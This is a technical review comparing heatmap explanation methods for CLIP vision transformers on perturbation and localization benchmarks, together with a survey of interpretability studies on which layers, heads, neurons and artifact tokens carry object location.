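Comparing the results for predicted and correct classes shows how much each method depends on the text. ViT-H/14 misclassifies about 22% of the images, and for those, explaining the predicted class instead of the correct one changes the class name in the text. This change lowered the negative score of patch contributions from 61.91 to 60.14. The score of relevance propagation went from 56.56 to 56.55, so its maps for this model apparently hardly depend on the text. On ViT-B/16, the same change lowered relevance propagation's score by 1.4 points.

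One pair of Grad-CAM figures for ViT-B/16 looks wrong. Explaining the predicted class instead of the correct one changes the scores from 45.26 and 22.86 to 32.01 and 36.52. But the model classifies about 70% of the images correctly, and for those the two maps should be identical. The other 30% are misclassified from the start and can add little to either score. A 13-point difference is therefore hard to explain unless the two runs used different settings. The correct-class figures in the table are safer to use, and they favour Grad-CAM.

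The ranking is similar on SigLIP-B/16, where relevance propagation scored 49.13 and 21.15 for the correct class, compared with 44.42 and 33.50 for Grad-CAM and 51.67 and 17.55 for LeGrad. Attention rollout also beat Grad-CAM, with 47.81 and 25.74. This comparison doesn't include patch contributions.

### Two ways to apply Grad-CAM

The Grad-CAM in the table weights token features. Bousselham and colleagues also tested the version based on attention heads, which they called AttentionCAM. Chefer, Gur and Wolf had used this version as their baseline.

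On the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP, AttentionCAM scored 34.12 on the positive test, compared with 22.86 for token features and 17.70 for relevance propagation. Switching from AttentionCAM to token features removes about two thirds of relevance propagation's apparent advantage. On a supervised ViT-B/16, the scores were 34.05, 26.99 and 16.75, so the switch removes about 40% of the advantage.

AttentionCAM does worse than the token-feature version on the two smaller CLIP models and better on the two larger ones. Relevance propagation outperforms the better of the two at every model size, by 3 to 5 points on the negative test and 2.5 to 11 points on the positive test. I would base the claim that it is more faithful on this comparison rather than on the raw gaps in the table.

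Other adjustments to Grad-CAM made little difference. On ViT-B/16, averaging its maps over all layers gave scores of 45.31 and 22.54, almost the same as the best single layer. Leaving the class token out of the gradient average made both scores somewhat worse, at 41.29 and 24.20.

### Deletion and insertion on ImageNet and COCO

Zhao and colleagues tested their own method, Grad-ECLIP, against several others on ViT-B/16. They took Grad-CAM from the second-to-last layer. On ImageNet they measured classification accuracy, using maps for the correct class. On MSCOCO they measured how often CLIP retrieves the right image for a caption or the right caption for an image. The table gives top-1 results, with deletion first (lower is better) and insertion second (higher is better).

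| Map | ImageNet classification | COCO image retrieval | COCO text retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.383 / 0.249 | 0.171 / 0.125 | 0.192 / 0.154 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.342 / 0.268 | 0.172 / 0.103 | 0.216 / 0.115 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.336 / 0.361 | 0.171 / 0.154 | 0.198 / 0.210 |
| MaskCLIP | 0.285 / 0.334 | 0.132 / 0.142 | 0.152 / 0.189 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.246 / 0.384 | 0.125 / 0.158 | 0.155 / 0.206 |

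Relevance propagation's advantage over Grad-CAM comes almost entirely from the insertion test. The regions it ranks highest are more often enough for CLIP to recognize the object, but removing them lowers accuracy only slightly more than removing Grad-CAM's. When scored by top-5 rather than top-1 accuracy on ImageNet, Grad-CAM is slightly better on deletion (0.563 against 0.573, where lower is better).

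MaskCLIP uses neither gradients nor attention weights. It passes each patch's value vector from the last attention layer through the later linear layers and compares the result with the text. This is similar to a last-layer patch contribution without the attention weight. MaskCLIP beats relevance propagation on every deletion test, but Zhao and colleagues didn't test patch contributions directly.

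Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score gives −0.074 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, 0.025 for relevance propagation and 0.137 for Grad-ECLIP. The curves cover only the first half of the pixels, with deletion starting from an intact image and insertion from an empty one, so a random order would score well below zero. A negative value therefore doesn't mean that a map is worse than random.

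Zhao and colleagues report p-values below 0.001 for several of Grad-ECLIP's leads, but these p-values are weak evidence that the ranking would hold on other images. The tests pair the steps of two averaged curves rather than individual images, and neighbouring steps are far from independent because they differ by only 0.5% of the pixels.

For the text encoder, they deleted or inserted one word at a time and measured retrieval again. They left out Grad-CAM because they considered it applicable only to images. For image retrieval, relevance propagation scored 0.108 on deletion and 0.115 on insertion, slightly better than attention rollout (0.122 and 0.105) and slightly worse than Grad-ECLIP (0.100 and 0.129). Those Grad-ECLIP scores combined eight layers. With only the last layer, it scored 0.112 and 0.106, worse than relevance propagation, so the number of layers matters at least as much as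 the choice between these two methods.

### Two results for patch contributions on ImageNet-Segmentation

Gandelsman and colleagues measured how well CLIP heatmaps match the outlined objects in ImageNet-Segmentation, and Bousselham and colleagues later published a table of results for the same dataset. The two papers report the same results for every baseline but different results for patch contributions.

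| Map | Pixel accuracy | mIoU | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 65.67 | 43.83 | 76.05 |
| Attention rollout | 60.63 | 40.64 | 74.47 |
| Grad-CAM | 70.27 | 44.50 | 70.30 |
| Method of Chefer, Gur and Wolf | 69.21 | 47.47 | 78.29 |
| Patch contributions, Gandelsman and colleagues | 75.21 | 54.50 | 81.61 |
| Patch contributions, Bousselham and colleagues | 73.01 | 40.26 | 81.40 |
| LeGrad | 77.52 | 58.66 | 82.49 |

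The earlier paper reports an mIoU of 54.50 for patch contributions, ten points better than Grad-CAM, while Bousselham and colleagues report 40.26, four points worse. The baselines can't be used to tell which figure is correct. All 18 baseline numbers are identical to two decimals in both papers, so Bousselham and colleagues almost certainly copied them instead of measuring them again. If they had rerun the earlier code, their result for patch contributions should have matched as well.

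The disagreement most likely comes from the threshold that turns a map into an outline. Bousselham and colleagues cut each rescaled map at 0.5. Gandelsman and colleagues don't state a threshold when describing the test, but they follow the protocol of Chefer, Gur and Wolf, whose *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* cuts each map at its mean. One very bright patch can push most of an object below 0.5, but the mean is usually much lower than that.

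The pattern across the three measures fits this explanation. Suppose an object covers 30 of an image's 100 patches. A low threshold marks 40 patches, 27 of them on the object, so 84 patches are classified correctly and the intersection over union (IoU) is 27/43, or 63%. A high threshold on the same map marks only 12 patches, all on the object. It classifies 82 patches correctly, but the IoU falls to 12/30, or 40%. In the published results, too, pixel accuracy changes little while mIoU changes a lot. The mAP, which doesn't depend on a threshold, differs by only 0.2 points.

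Two other explanations are possible but less convincing. The models may differ, since Bousselham and colleagues used ViT-B/16 and Gandelsman and colleagues don't give a model size alongside their result. The heatmaps may also have been processed differently, since Gandelsman and colleagues subtract the average heatmap over all ImageNet classes, a step that the later paper doesn't mention. Either difference would change how the patches rank, and should therefore change the mAP too. The two effects could happen to cancel, so only a run with both thresholds on the same maps would settle the question.

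If the threshold is the cause, the 40.26 is comparable with LeGrad's 58.66 but not with the copied 44.50 for Grad-CAM. The mAP is a better basis for comparison, and in both papers patch contributions score about 11 points higher than Grad-CAM on it.

The labels of the copied rows are also ambiguous. Bousselham and colleagues label the 47.47 as CheferCAM, their name for the ICCV method, which is the relevance propagation described here. But Gandelsman and colleagues cite only the CVPR paper for that row, so the number probably belongs to the older method, which includes an LRP step. The two methods performed almost equally in perturbation tests on supervised models, so 47.47 is still a reasonable estimate for relevance propagation. The Grad-CAM row probably uses the version based on attention heads, since Gandelsman and colleagues refer to the CVPR paper for details of the baselines.

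### OpenImagesV7 and the effect of a fixed threshold

OpenImagesV7 is a harder localization test, with 36,702 validation images, 5,827 class labels and annotated points instead of outlines. Bousselham and colleagues again threshold the maps at 0.5 and report point-wise mIoU.

| Map | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.94 | 1.60 | 0.85 |
| Attention rollout | 8.75 | 6.85 | 5.82 |
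| Grad-CAM | 8.72 | 2.80 | 2.46 |
| Relevance propagation | 5.87 | 2.51 | 9.49 |
| Patch contributions | 9.44 | 21.73 | 23.74 |
| LeGrad | 48.38 | 47.69 | 46.51 |

Grad-CAM beats relevance propagation on two of the three models. The scores on SigLIP-B/16 are 6.97 and 1.94, while the difference on ViT-L/14 is only 0.3 points. The comparison favors Grad-CAM because Bousselham and colleagues tried several layers for it and kept the best one. Attention rollout, which ignores the text, does better than Grad-CAM on all three models, so these low scores are poor evidence that either Grad-CAM or relevance propagation finds the named object.

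The threshold probably affects scores on this test more than the quality of the maps does. Raw attention reaches an mAP of 76.05 on ImageNet-Segmentation but scores below 2 here, as would happen if almost all the values in its maps were below 0.5. LeGrad's score on ViT-B/16 is five times that of patch contributions, although the two are nearly tied in the perturbation tests and on mAP. LeGrad averages over many layers and tokens, which spreads the brightness more evenly and keeps more of the object above the threshold.

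Zhao and colleagues used five localization measures on ImageNet-S, a separate dataset of 12,419 images with a similar name. Only the measures in the last two columns require a threshold.

| Map | Pointing game | Energy pointing game | Average precision | Pixel accuracy | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.122 | 0.132 | 0.288 | 0.028 | 0.001 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.185 | 0.315 | 0.405 | 0.546 | 0.125 |
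| Relevance propagation | 0.471 | 0.444 | 0.407 | 0.477 | 0.089 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.890 | 0.600 | 0.566 | 0.706 | 0.287 |

Relevance propagation is well ahead of Grad-CAM on both pointing games and level with it on average precision, but it loses on both measures that use a threshold. Its brightest point falls on the object in 47% of images, compared with 18% for Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM covers more of the object. This fits the isolated bright patches that relevance propagation produces on CLIP, and it means that the better method depends on whether the user needs a point or an outline. (The pixel accuracy here seems to count only pixels on the object. Otherwise the nearly empty maps of raw attention would get most of the background right and score far above 0.028.)

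### The gap is larger on supervised classifiers

Relevance propagation owes its reputation partly to results for supervised vision transformers, where its lead in localization is much larger than for CLIP. The table shows the ImageNet-Segmentation results from *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* alongside those for CLIP from Gandelsman and colleagues.

| Map | mIoU, supervised ViT-Base | mIoU, CLIP | mAP, supervised ViT-Base | mAP, CLIP |
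|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 40.82 | 44.50 | 71.60 | 70.30 |
| Raw attention | 46.37 | 43.83 | 80.24 | 76.05 |
| Attention rollout | 55.42 | 40.64 | 84.76 | 74.47 |
| Method of Chefer, Gur and Wolf | 61.95 | 47.47 | 86.03 | 78.29 |

The CVPR method leads Grad-CAM by 21 points of mIoU on the supervised model but by only 3 on CLIP. A different threshold could explain part of the change but not all of it, because mAP also falls, by 4 to 10 points for every map that uses attention and by about 1 point for Grad-CAM. This agrees with Zhao and colleagues' observation that CLIP's attention is unusually sparse. Results from supervised transformers therefore overstate how well relevance propagation outlines objects in CLIP.

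### Masked images and the choice of filler

Perturbation tests feed the model images unlike any it saw in training. If accuracy falls after someone blanks out a region, the cause may be the missing content or the strange appearance of the blank. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, measured how much this matters for a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans. They compared seven heatmap methods and four ways of removing a patch. Three of the removal methods replace the patch with a fixed intensity, and the fourth, attention masking, stops the network from attending to it.

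With black filler, all the methods scored between 0.346 and 0.358 on deletion, where lower is better. A random ranking scored 0.355, so the test showed little difference between the heatmaps and chance. With attention masking, the difference was much larger: the best methods scored 0.336 and the random ranking 0.512.

Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout were consistently the two best methods. Gradient attention rollout combines attention with gradients across layers, much as relevance propagation does. It was marginally ahead with black filler, Grad-CAM was slightly ahead with white filler and with the scan's minimum intensity, and the two tied under attention masking. On insertion, Grad-CAM scored 0.637 and gradient attention rollout scored 0.621. These differences are small compared with the confidence intervals.

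The study used 116 test scans and a model that was right only 57% of the time, so its ranking may not carry over to CLIP. But it shows that Grad-CAM can match a gradient-weighted rollout on a transformer, so Grad-CAM's collapse on the largest CLIP models seems more likely to come from how it was adapted than from the method itself. The study also gives a good reason to repeat the CLIP tests with attention masking.

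Poolpol and colleagues also averaged each method's maps over all classes, which removes the class-specific information. The methods then differed much less, and Grad-CAM's deletion score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475. Much of a method's score on these tests therefore comes from class-specific information. Comparing a CLIP map that uses the text with one that doesn't, such as raw attention, has the same problem.

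### Comparisons by other researchers

Most comparisons come from people promoting their own method, but some papers test relevance propagation only as a baseline. In *gScoreCAM*, Chen, Li and colleagues drew a box around the bright region of each map and compared it with the true box. They chose the threshold for each image separately on COCO and PartImageNet and searched for the best one on ImageNet-v2, which avoids the problem of a fixed threshold of 0.5.

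Relevance propagation found 47.79% of objects on ImageNet-v2, compared with 38.90% for Grad-CAM. On COCO it found 12.82% compared with 11.59%, and on PartImageNet it found 11.80% of object parts compared with 10.91%. These differences may not be due to the methods alone, because relevance propagation ran on ViT-B/32 and Grad-CAM on the convolutional RN50x16, which has a finer grid. Both did worse on ImageNet-v2 than a fixed bright spot in the centre of every image, which found 52.5%.

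Chen and colleagues also ran their own activation-map method on ViT-B/32. It weights each feature channel by the CLIP score of the image masked with that channel and uses gradients only to select the channels. It scored 45.26%, 12.73% and 10.67%. With the same encoder, relevance propagation scored slightly higher on all three datasets.

In *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) tested relevance propagation and Grad-ECLIP against their own method, FIxLIP. FIxLIP masks random sets of image patches and words, records the CLIP score each time, and fits a value to every token and every pair of tokens. Their tests use the CLIP score instead of classification accuracy, so they also detect regions that raise the score of every class.

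One test used each explanation to predict how CLIP's scores would rank many masked versions of each of 1,000 COCO image-text pairs. For the earlier methods, the rank correlation with the real scores was only about 0.5. FIxLIP found tokens whose removal raises the score, but relevance propagation and Grad-ECLIP could not, which is unsurprising because both clip negative values.

The other test combines photographs of different objects into one image and pairs it with text that names the objects. The method has to link each name to the right photograph.

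| Method | 1 object | 2 objects | 3 objects | 4 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance propagation | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| FIxLIP, Shapley version | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

With four objects, a random explanation scores 0.25, so the two gradient methods are close to chance. This is expected because both give each patch a single value for the whole text. The small difference between relevance propagation and Grad-ECLIP is more informative, because Zhao and colleagues report a large lead for Grad-ECLIP on single-object images. Baniecki and colleagues didn't test Grad-CAM or patch contributions, so the perturbation results for patch contributions still come from Bousselham and colleagues.

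### Speed

The table gives ViT-B/16 heatmaps per second. The figures for Zhao and colleagues are converted from their seconds per image on an RTX 3090 graphics card.

| Method | Bousselham and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 108 | 88 |
| LeGrad | 96 | – |
| Grad-ECLIP | – | 61 |
| Relevance propagation | 21 | 44 |
| Patch contributions | 3.8 | – |
| RISE | – | 0.16 |

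Grad-CAM is two to five times as fast as relevance propagation, which multiplies a matrix for every layer it covers. The two papers may have used different numbers of layers, which would help explain why their speed ratios differ. Both methods are fast enough for interactive use. RISE, which needs thousands of masked copies of each image, takes about six seconds per map.

Patch contributions are the slowest of the methods that don't mask the image, taking about a quarter of a second per image. But further texts for the same image add almost no time. At the speeds Bousselham and colleagues measured, patch contributions become faster than relevance propagation at about six texts per image. They would be much faster for a segmentation task with hundreds of class names.

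## Where in the network localization happens

CLIP is trained without information about where objects are, yet patch contributions often fall on the object that the text names. Somewhere in the image encoder, patch tokens come to describe what is at their position, and attention moves that content into the class token. Researchers have looked for the layers responsible in two ways. Some intervene by changing part of the network and measuring the effect on its output, which gives causal evidence. Others compare internal vectors with texts or object outlines without changing the network. Their evidence is correlational, because a vector can contain information that the network never uses.

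### The layers that write the image embedding

The MLP blocks add little image-specific information directly to the embedding. In the ablations described earlier, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the MLPs' direct contributions with their average across images, and ImageNet accuracy fell by only 1 to 3 points. Doing the same with the class token's contribution to itself through attention lowered accuracy by about one point.

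They then averaged the attention layers cumulatively, starting at the input. Accuracy hardly changed until they reached the last four layers, then dropped drastically. Four layers are a third of ViT-B/16 but an eighth of ViT-H/14.

The paper shows this result as a curve, but its TextSpan test allows a rough estimate for ViT-L/14. That test replaced the direct contributions of the first 20 attention layers and all the MLPs with their averages, and reduced each remaining head to 60 text directions. Together these changes caused a drop of 2.5 points. Since the MLPs account for about 1.1 of those points, the direct contributions of the first 20 attention layers probably account for little more than one.

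The ablation has already averaged all the earlier layers by the time the curve drops, so it shows that the last four layers are enough for classification, but not how well the earlier layers would do alone.

The ablation gives causal evidence only about the final sum, because it edits terms after the network has finished running. By then, the late heads have already drawn on tokens that the early layers built. A much smaller change inside the network does far more damage. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) set about ten MLP neurons in the first half of an OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 to zero and let the later layers respond. ImageNet accuracy fell by about 20%, whereas mean-ablating the direct contributions of all the MLPs in the same type of model lowers accuracy by only about three points. The comparison isn't exact, because zeroing also removes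 whatever the neurons add to every image, but these few neurons clearly have large indirect effects.

### Localization in the last four layers

In *TraceCLIP*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested whether the late heads draw on the right patches, which classification accuracy doesn't show. They computed patch contributions one layer at a time on the COCO validation images. For region accuracy, they averaged the contributions inside an object's true box and checked whether the right category name matched the average best. For pointing accuracy, they checked whether the patch that best matched the object's name lay inside the box. They ran the same tests on several other vectors from the last layer.

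| Vector compared with the text | ViT-B/16, region | ViT-B/16, pointing | ViT-L/14, region | ViT-L/14, pointing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch contributions, fourth layer from the end | 7.9 | 38.4 | 35.8 | 60.8 |
| Patch contributions, third from the end | 25.5 | 60.9 | 32.9 | 60.9 |
| Patch contributions, second from the end | 37.0 | 62.7 | 42.8 | 64.9 |
| Patch contributions, last layer | 43.1 | 65.7 | 47.1 | 68.9 |
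| Value vectors, last layer | 8.4 | 21.8 | 7.4 | 26.4 |
| Patch tokens entering the last layer | 5.2 | 15.7 | 0.9 | 12.2 |
| Attention output for the patch tokens, last layer | 35.7 | 48.9 | 37.9 | 55.5 |
| The same, after adding it to the residual stream | 15.1 | 19.2 | 9.9 | 13.8 |
| Final patch tokens | 11.3 | 19.9 | 8.7 | 14.0 |

Each patch's contribution to the class token localizes objects far better than the patch tokens do. The final patch tokens even match the object's name slightly better outside the object's bounding box than inside it. Localization becomes good four layers from the end in ViT-L/14 and three layers from the end in ViT-B/16.

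The tokens entering the last layer must already contain much of the information about the object, despite their low scores, because the last layer's patch contributions depend only on those tokens, the attention weights and fixed matrices. The scores are low because this information lies in directions that the final projection doesn't align with the text embedding. Each head's value and output matrices convert the information into a form that matches text.

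The value vectors undergo the same kind of transformation but localize poorly. They differ mainly in lacking the class token's attention weights. These weights vary between heads, so they determine which patches stand out and which heads dominate a patch's contribution. Liu and colleagues conclude that attention selects the content most relevant to the image embedding.

The attention output for the patch tokens also localizes fairly well, but this localization is lost when the layer adds the output to the residual stream, where the content already in each token seems to outweigh it. The last MLP isn't the main cause, since replacing its output with the average over all positions changed pointing accuracy only from 19.9% to 18.1% in ViT-B/16. CLIP therefore has spatial information that its standard output obscures, which helps explain why methods that alter attention between patches can produce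 good segmentations without further training.

Nearly all of this evidence is correlational. The patch contributions are at least real terms of the image embedding, whereas CLIP discards the last layer's outputs for the patch tokens. But Liu and colleagues didn't test the contributions by removing them and measuring the change in the CLIP score.

### Second-order effects of neurons

MLP neurons in earlier layers affect the embedding mostly through attention. A neuron writes a fixed vector into a token, scaled by its activation there, and a later head may move that vector to the class token. In their paper on neurons, Gandelsman and colleagues call the sum over all such routes the neuron's second-order effect:

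$$\phi_n^l = \sum_{l'=l+1}^{L}\sum_{h}\sum_{i} \left(p_i^{l,n}\,\alpha_i^{l',h}\right) P\,W^{l',h}\,w^{l,n}$$

Here $p_i^{l,n}$ is the activation of neuron $n$ in layer $l$ at token $i$, and $w^{l,n}$ is the vector the neuron writes. The factor $\alpha_i^{l',h}$ is the weight that head $h$ of the later layer $l'$ gives that token when updating the class token. The formula leaves out layer normalization for simplicity.

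In OpenAI's ViT-B/32, replacing neurons' second-order effects with their mean lowered accuracy most in layers 8 to 10, counting from zero. These neurons are in or just before the attention layers with the largest direct contributions to the embedding, layers 9 to 11. Each neuron matters for less than 2% of images. Replacing its effect with the mean only on the 100 images where the effect was largest lowered accuracy significantly, while doing so on all the other images hardly changed accuracy.

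These neurons also contain spatial information. To segment an object, Gandelsman and colleagues took the 200 neurons in layers 8 to 10 whose effects were most closely aligned with the class name, and averaged their activations at each patch. The resulting maps had an mAP of 84.9 on ImageNet-Segmentation, compared with 84.1 for patch contributions from the same model. They also covered more of each object, whereas patch contributions tended to highlight its most distinctive parts.

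The ablations give causal evidence for the routes they cover, but the segmentation result is correlational. The averaged map shows where the neurons are active but does not account for how much each patch contributed to the class token. A patch can therefore be bright in the map even if no later head uses it.

The analysis also holds the attention weights fixed, so it misses neurons that change where later heads attend. That is a serious gap for a study of localization, and Gandelsman and colleagues leave it to future work. A neuron's total effect combines its effects through different heads, which Bu and Gandelsman separate only for CLIP's convolutional encoders.

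### Differences between models

Bousselham and colleagues varied the number of layers that LeGrad averages. In the negative perturbation test, ViT-B/16 did best with few layers, while ViT-L/14 and ViT-H/14 improved with more. On OpenImagesV7, all three models improved with more layers until the results levelled off, and the larger models needed more layers to reach that point.

*LeGrad* concludes that larger models spread the transfer of information into the class token over more layers. Its test doesn't show this, because the score for a layer uses the average of all tokens at that layer instead of the final class token. The mean-ablation results concern the class token directly, and the last four attention layers were enough even for ViT-H/14. Both results would make sense if patch tokens in larger models begin to match the text long before the class token collects most of their content.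 The *TraceCLIP* results also fit this explanation, since localization four layers from the end is much better in ViT-L/14 than in ViT-B/16.

The layers where localization happens can also differ between models with the same architecture. Bousselham and colleagues compared ViT-L/14 models trained on different data. In each layer, they averaged LeGrad's gradients inside the outlined objects of PascalVOC, a dataset with 20 object classes. The last layer had the highest average in OpenAI's model and in one trained on LAION-400M, but in MetaCLIP the second-to-last layer did. The middle layers were more prominent in the LAION-400M model than in the others.

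The best layer also depends on the object. For most classes it was near the end, but the middle layers responded more strongly to "person" in all the models that Bousselham and colleagues examined. They suggest that the network recognizes people in earlier layers because people are so common in the training data, but they don't test this explanation.

These averages are weak evidence about localization. They include only positions inside the object, so a layer whose gradients are high everywhere would score as well as one that singles out the object. Each model's averages are also rescaled so that the lowest layer gets 0 and the highest gets 1, which hides whether the layers differ by a little or a lot. The comparison does show that a layer chosen on one CLIP model may be a poor choice for another, which matters for Grad-CAM and for relevance propagation with a fixed start layer.

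### From token position to image region

Heatmaps place a token's value over its original patch, although attention may by then have mixed in content from elsewhere in the image.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) demonstrates this in a vision transformer that counts objects. Huang and Chang fine-tuned a supervised ViT-B/32 on artificial images with one to ten black shapes, each exactly filling one or three patches. They then used activation patching, which copies a token's state from one run of the network into the same layer of another run, then runs the remaining layers. If the output moves towards that of the first run, the copied state must have influenced it.

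Suppose one image contains shapes A and B, and another contains only A. In the early layers, copying B's token into the second image changed the predicted count from 1 to 2, as one would expect if the token described its own patch. In the middle layers, copying A's token from the first image into the second had the same effect, even though A looks identical in both. A's token must therefore have contained information about the rest of the first image. A heatmap based on that token would show B's influence at A's location.

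In the final layers, copying A's token no longer changed the count, but copying the class token did. Huang and Chang also trained linear classifiers, known as probes, to read the count from single tokens. Probes on the object tokens exceeded 90% accuracy only in the final layers, where those tokens no longer affected the prediction. Probes on the class token could read the count by the middle layers, where copying that token still had no effect. Someone relying on probes alone would have picked the wrong layers, and the same could happen with text matches or neuron maps in CLIP.

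Counting requires the network to combine information from the whole image, so this model may mix its tokens more than CLIP does when it recognizes a dog. CLIP's patch contributions also point to the right object in about two thirds of cases, so mixing can't have destroyed all relation between token and position. But the boxes in that test are large compared with a patch, so content could move from a dog's tail to its head without lowering the score. Good object localization therefore doesn't show that the individual bright patches are correct.

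In supervised vision transformers, the final patch tokens can still represent what is at their own positions. Joseph, in *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems*, applied an ImageNet model's classifier to every final patch token of a photograph of a cat sitting in a toilet. The classifier labeled the patches on the cat "cat" and those on the toilet "toilet". This evidence is correlational, since the model classifies the image from the class token alone. In CLIP, by contrast, patch tokens in the upper layers store global information, and Joseph lists the reason as an open problem. Self-attention may be part of the reason. *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that self-attention makes patch tokens and the class token markedly more similar, though the normalization before the next attention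 block largely reverses this.

*LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025) tested whether CLIP could name parts of objects when its attention was restricted. Attention ran normally up to a chosen layer, and after that only among the class token and the patches of the target region. This improved the naming of parts considerably, although CLIP remained poor at it. The late patch tokens therefore still held information about their own region that the class token could use. The restriction worked best when it started at layer 22, close to the end of a 24-layer encoder such as ViT-L/14. Starting earlier worked less well, presumably because the region's tokens needed context from the rest of the image. That context would be counted as part of the region's contribution when a score is decomposed by patch.

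### Artifact tokens and registers

In some tokens, global information replaces the local content. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023), studied tokens with far longer vectors than the rest. These tokens mostly appear on uniform background, such as empty sky, and attract much of the class token's attention. Jiang and colleagues trained a classifier on one such token per image in DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without text. It reached 84.5% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 85.6% for the class token and 73.3% for an ordinary token from the centre of the image.

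Darcet and colleagues removed the artifacts by training the models from scratch with registers, which are extra tokens that belong to no patch. One register was enough to clear the visible artifacts in DINOv2, though additional registers improved ImageNet accuracy. *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* (2026) cites DINOv3 results suggesting that training very large models may require measures beyond registers.

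Jiang and colleagues traced the artifacts in OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16 to layer 6. Across 1,000 ImageNet images, the very long vectors first appeared after that layer's MLP, and the class token then attended strongly to them. Fewer than ten neurons in the layer were consistently very active at those positions.

They then moved the artifacts by copying each responsible neuron's highest activation to a patch of their choice and setting its activation to zero everywhere else. The long vector and the class token's attention moved to the chosen patch, while the same intervention on random neurons had little effect. This is causal evidence that a few neurons in the middle of the network determine where the last layer attends. The second-order analysis leaves out this kind of influence.

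The same technique shows that artifacts erase local content. Jiang and colleagues took photographs with misleading words written on them and moved the artifacts onto the writing. The share of images that CLIP classified as the written word fell from 50.5% to 7.5%. Painting over the writing gave almost the same result (7.6%), so moving the artifacts apparently stopped the class token from receiving the words from those patches or anywhere else.

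If a late head takes object information from an artifact token on the sky, the heatmap correctly attributes the contribution to that token but highlights the sky instead of the object. It is unclear how often this happens, because a large attention weight produces a large contribution only if the vector that the head moves also matches the text. Bousselham and colleagues report gradients close to zero for such tokens, which suggests that the match is often poor. Raw attention maps don't account for this match, so artifact tokens should distort them more.

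Registers can also help CLIP models trained without them. Jiang and colleagues added an empty token at inference and moved the artifacts into it. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 71.3% for ViT-B/16 and 76.4% for ViT-L/14. On ImageNet-Segmentation, OpenCLIP's raw attention maps improved from 34.7 to 40.0 in mIoU and from 79.2 to 82.1 in mAP, although pixel accuracy fell from 76.0% to 74.2%.

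Artifacts explain only part of CLIP's difficulty with localization. In a test of finding objects from patch features without labels, the added register raised DINOv2's score on COCO images from 25.4 to 41.9 but OpenCLIP's only from 23.4 to 23.6. A register also doesn't return global information to the patches it came from. The heatmap has no place for the register's contribution, so an analysis of patch contributions should report it separately.

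### Interventions on localization

The most direct interventions are on models that answer questions about images. These models pass patch tokens from an image encoder to a language model, so the intervention results apply to the language model's layers and only indirectly to the CLIP score.

*Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests the LLaVA and InternVL model families. The researchers blocked the tokens after the image from attending to the object's tokens, either in one layer or in six layers at a time. Localization accuracy dropped sharply when they did this in the early to middle layers of LLaVA or the middle to late layers of InternVL. Classification stayed largely stable, so the models could usually still name the object. This may be because the tokens around the object also identify it, or because the unblocked layers supplied the missing information.

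The same paper looks for the attention heads responsible. It runs the model on an image with an object and on a copy without it, then transfers one head's output from the first run to the second. If the answer improves, the head carries relevant information. *Grounding Isn't Knowing* (2026) ranks heads by a similar measure and sets a growing share of them to zero. Zeroing the heads ranked highest for localization reduced localization fastest. It also made answers about spatial relations, such as which object is on the left, much worse, although mostly different heads ranked highest for that task.

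*Who Is Left of Whom?* (2026) is more directly relevant to interpreting heatmaps. The researchers swapped the positions of objects in artificial scenes, then tried to restore the original answer with activation patching. Copying all the image tokens restored it almost completely. Copying only the tokens inside the object's box was less effective, and copying a strip of tokens containing the object worked better than copying the box. Information about an object's position is therefore not confined to the tokens that cover it.

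Intervening on a single head can change an image encoder's output. Joseph found a head in layer 11 of the ImageNet model whose output to the class token could switch the prediction from tabby cat to Border collie. The head drew on patches showing the cat's ears and face, which links it to both an image region and a prediction, but only for one image. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) removed each of the 144 heads of a CLIP ViT-B model in turn. Removing a single harmful head raised average retrieval recall by up to 1.2%. This is causal evidence about a head's usefulness, but it doesn't show where in the image the head gets its information.

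The work on written text described earlier comes closest to a causal test of localization in CLIP. Redirecting selected heads' attention away from the writing changed CLIP's predictions, so the intervention identifies both the heads and the type of content they use. The same experiment would be harder with ordinary objects because a dog, unlike a written word, usually produces much the same response as its surroundings in a head sensitive to texture or colour.
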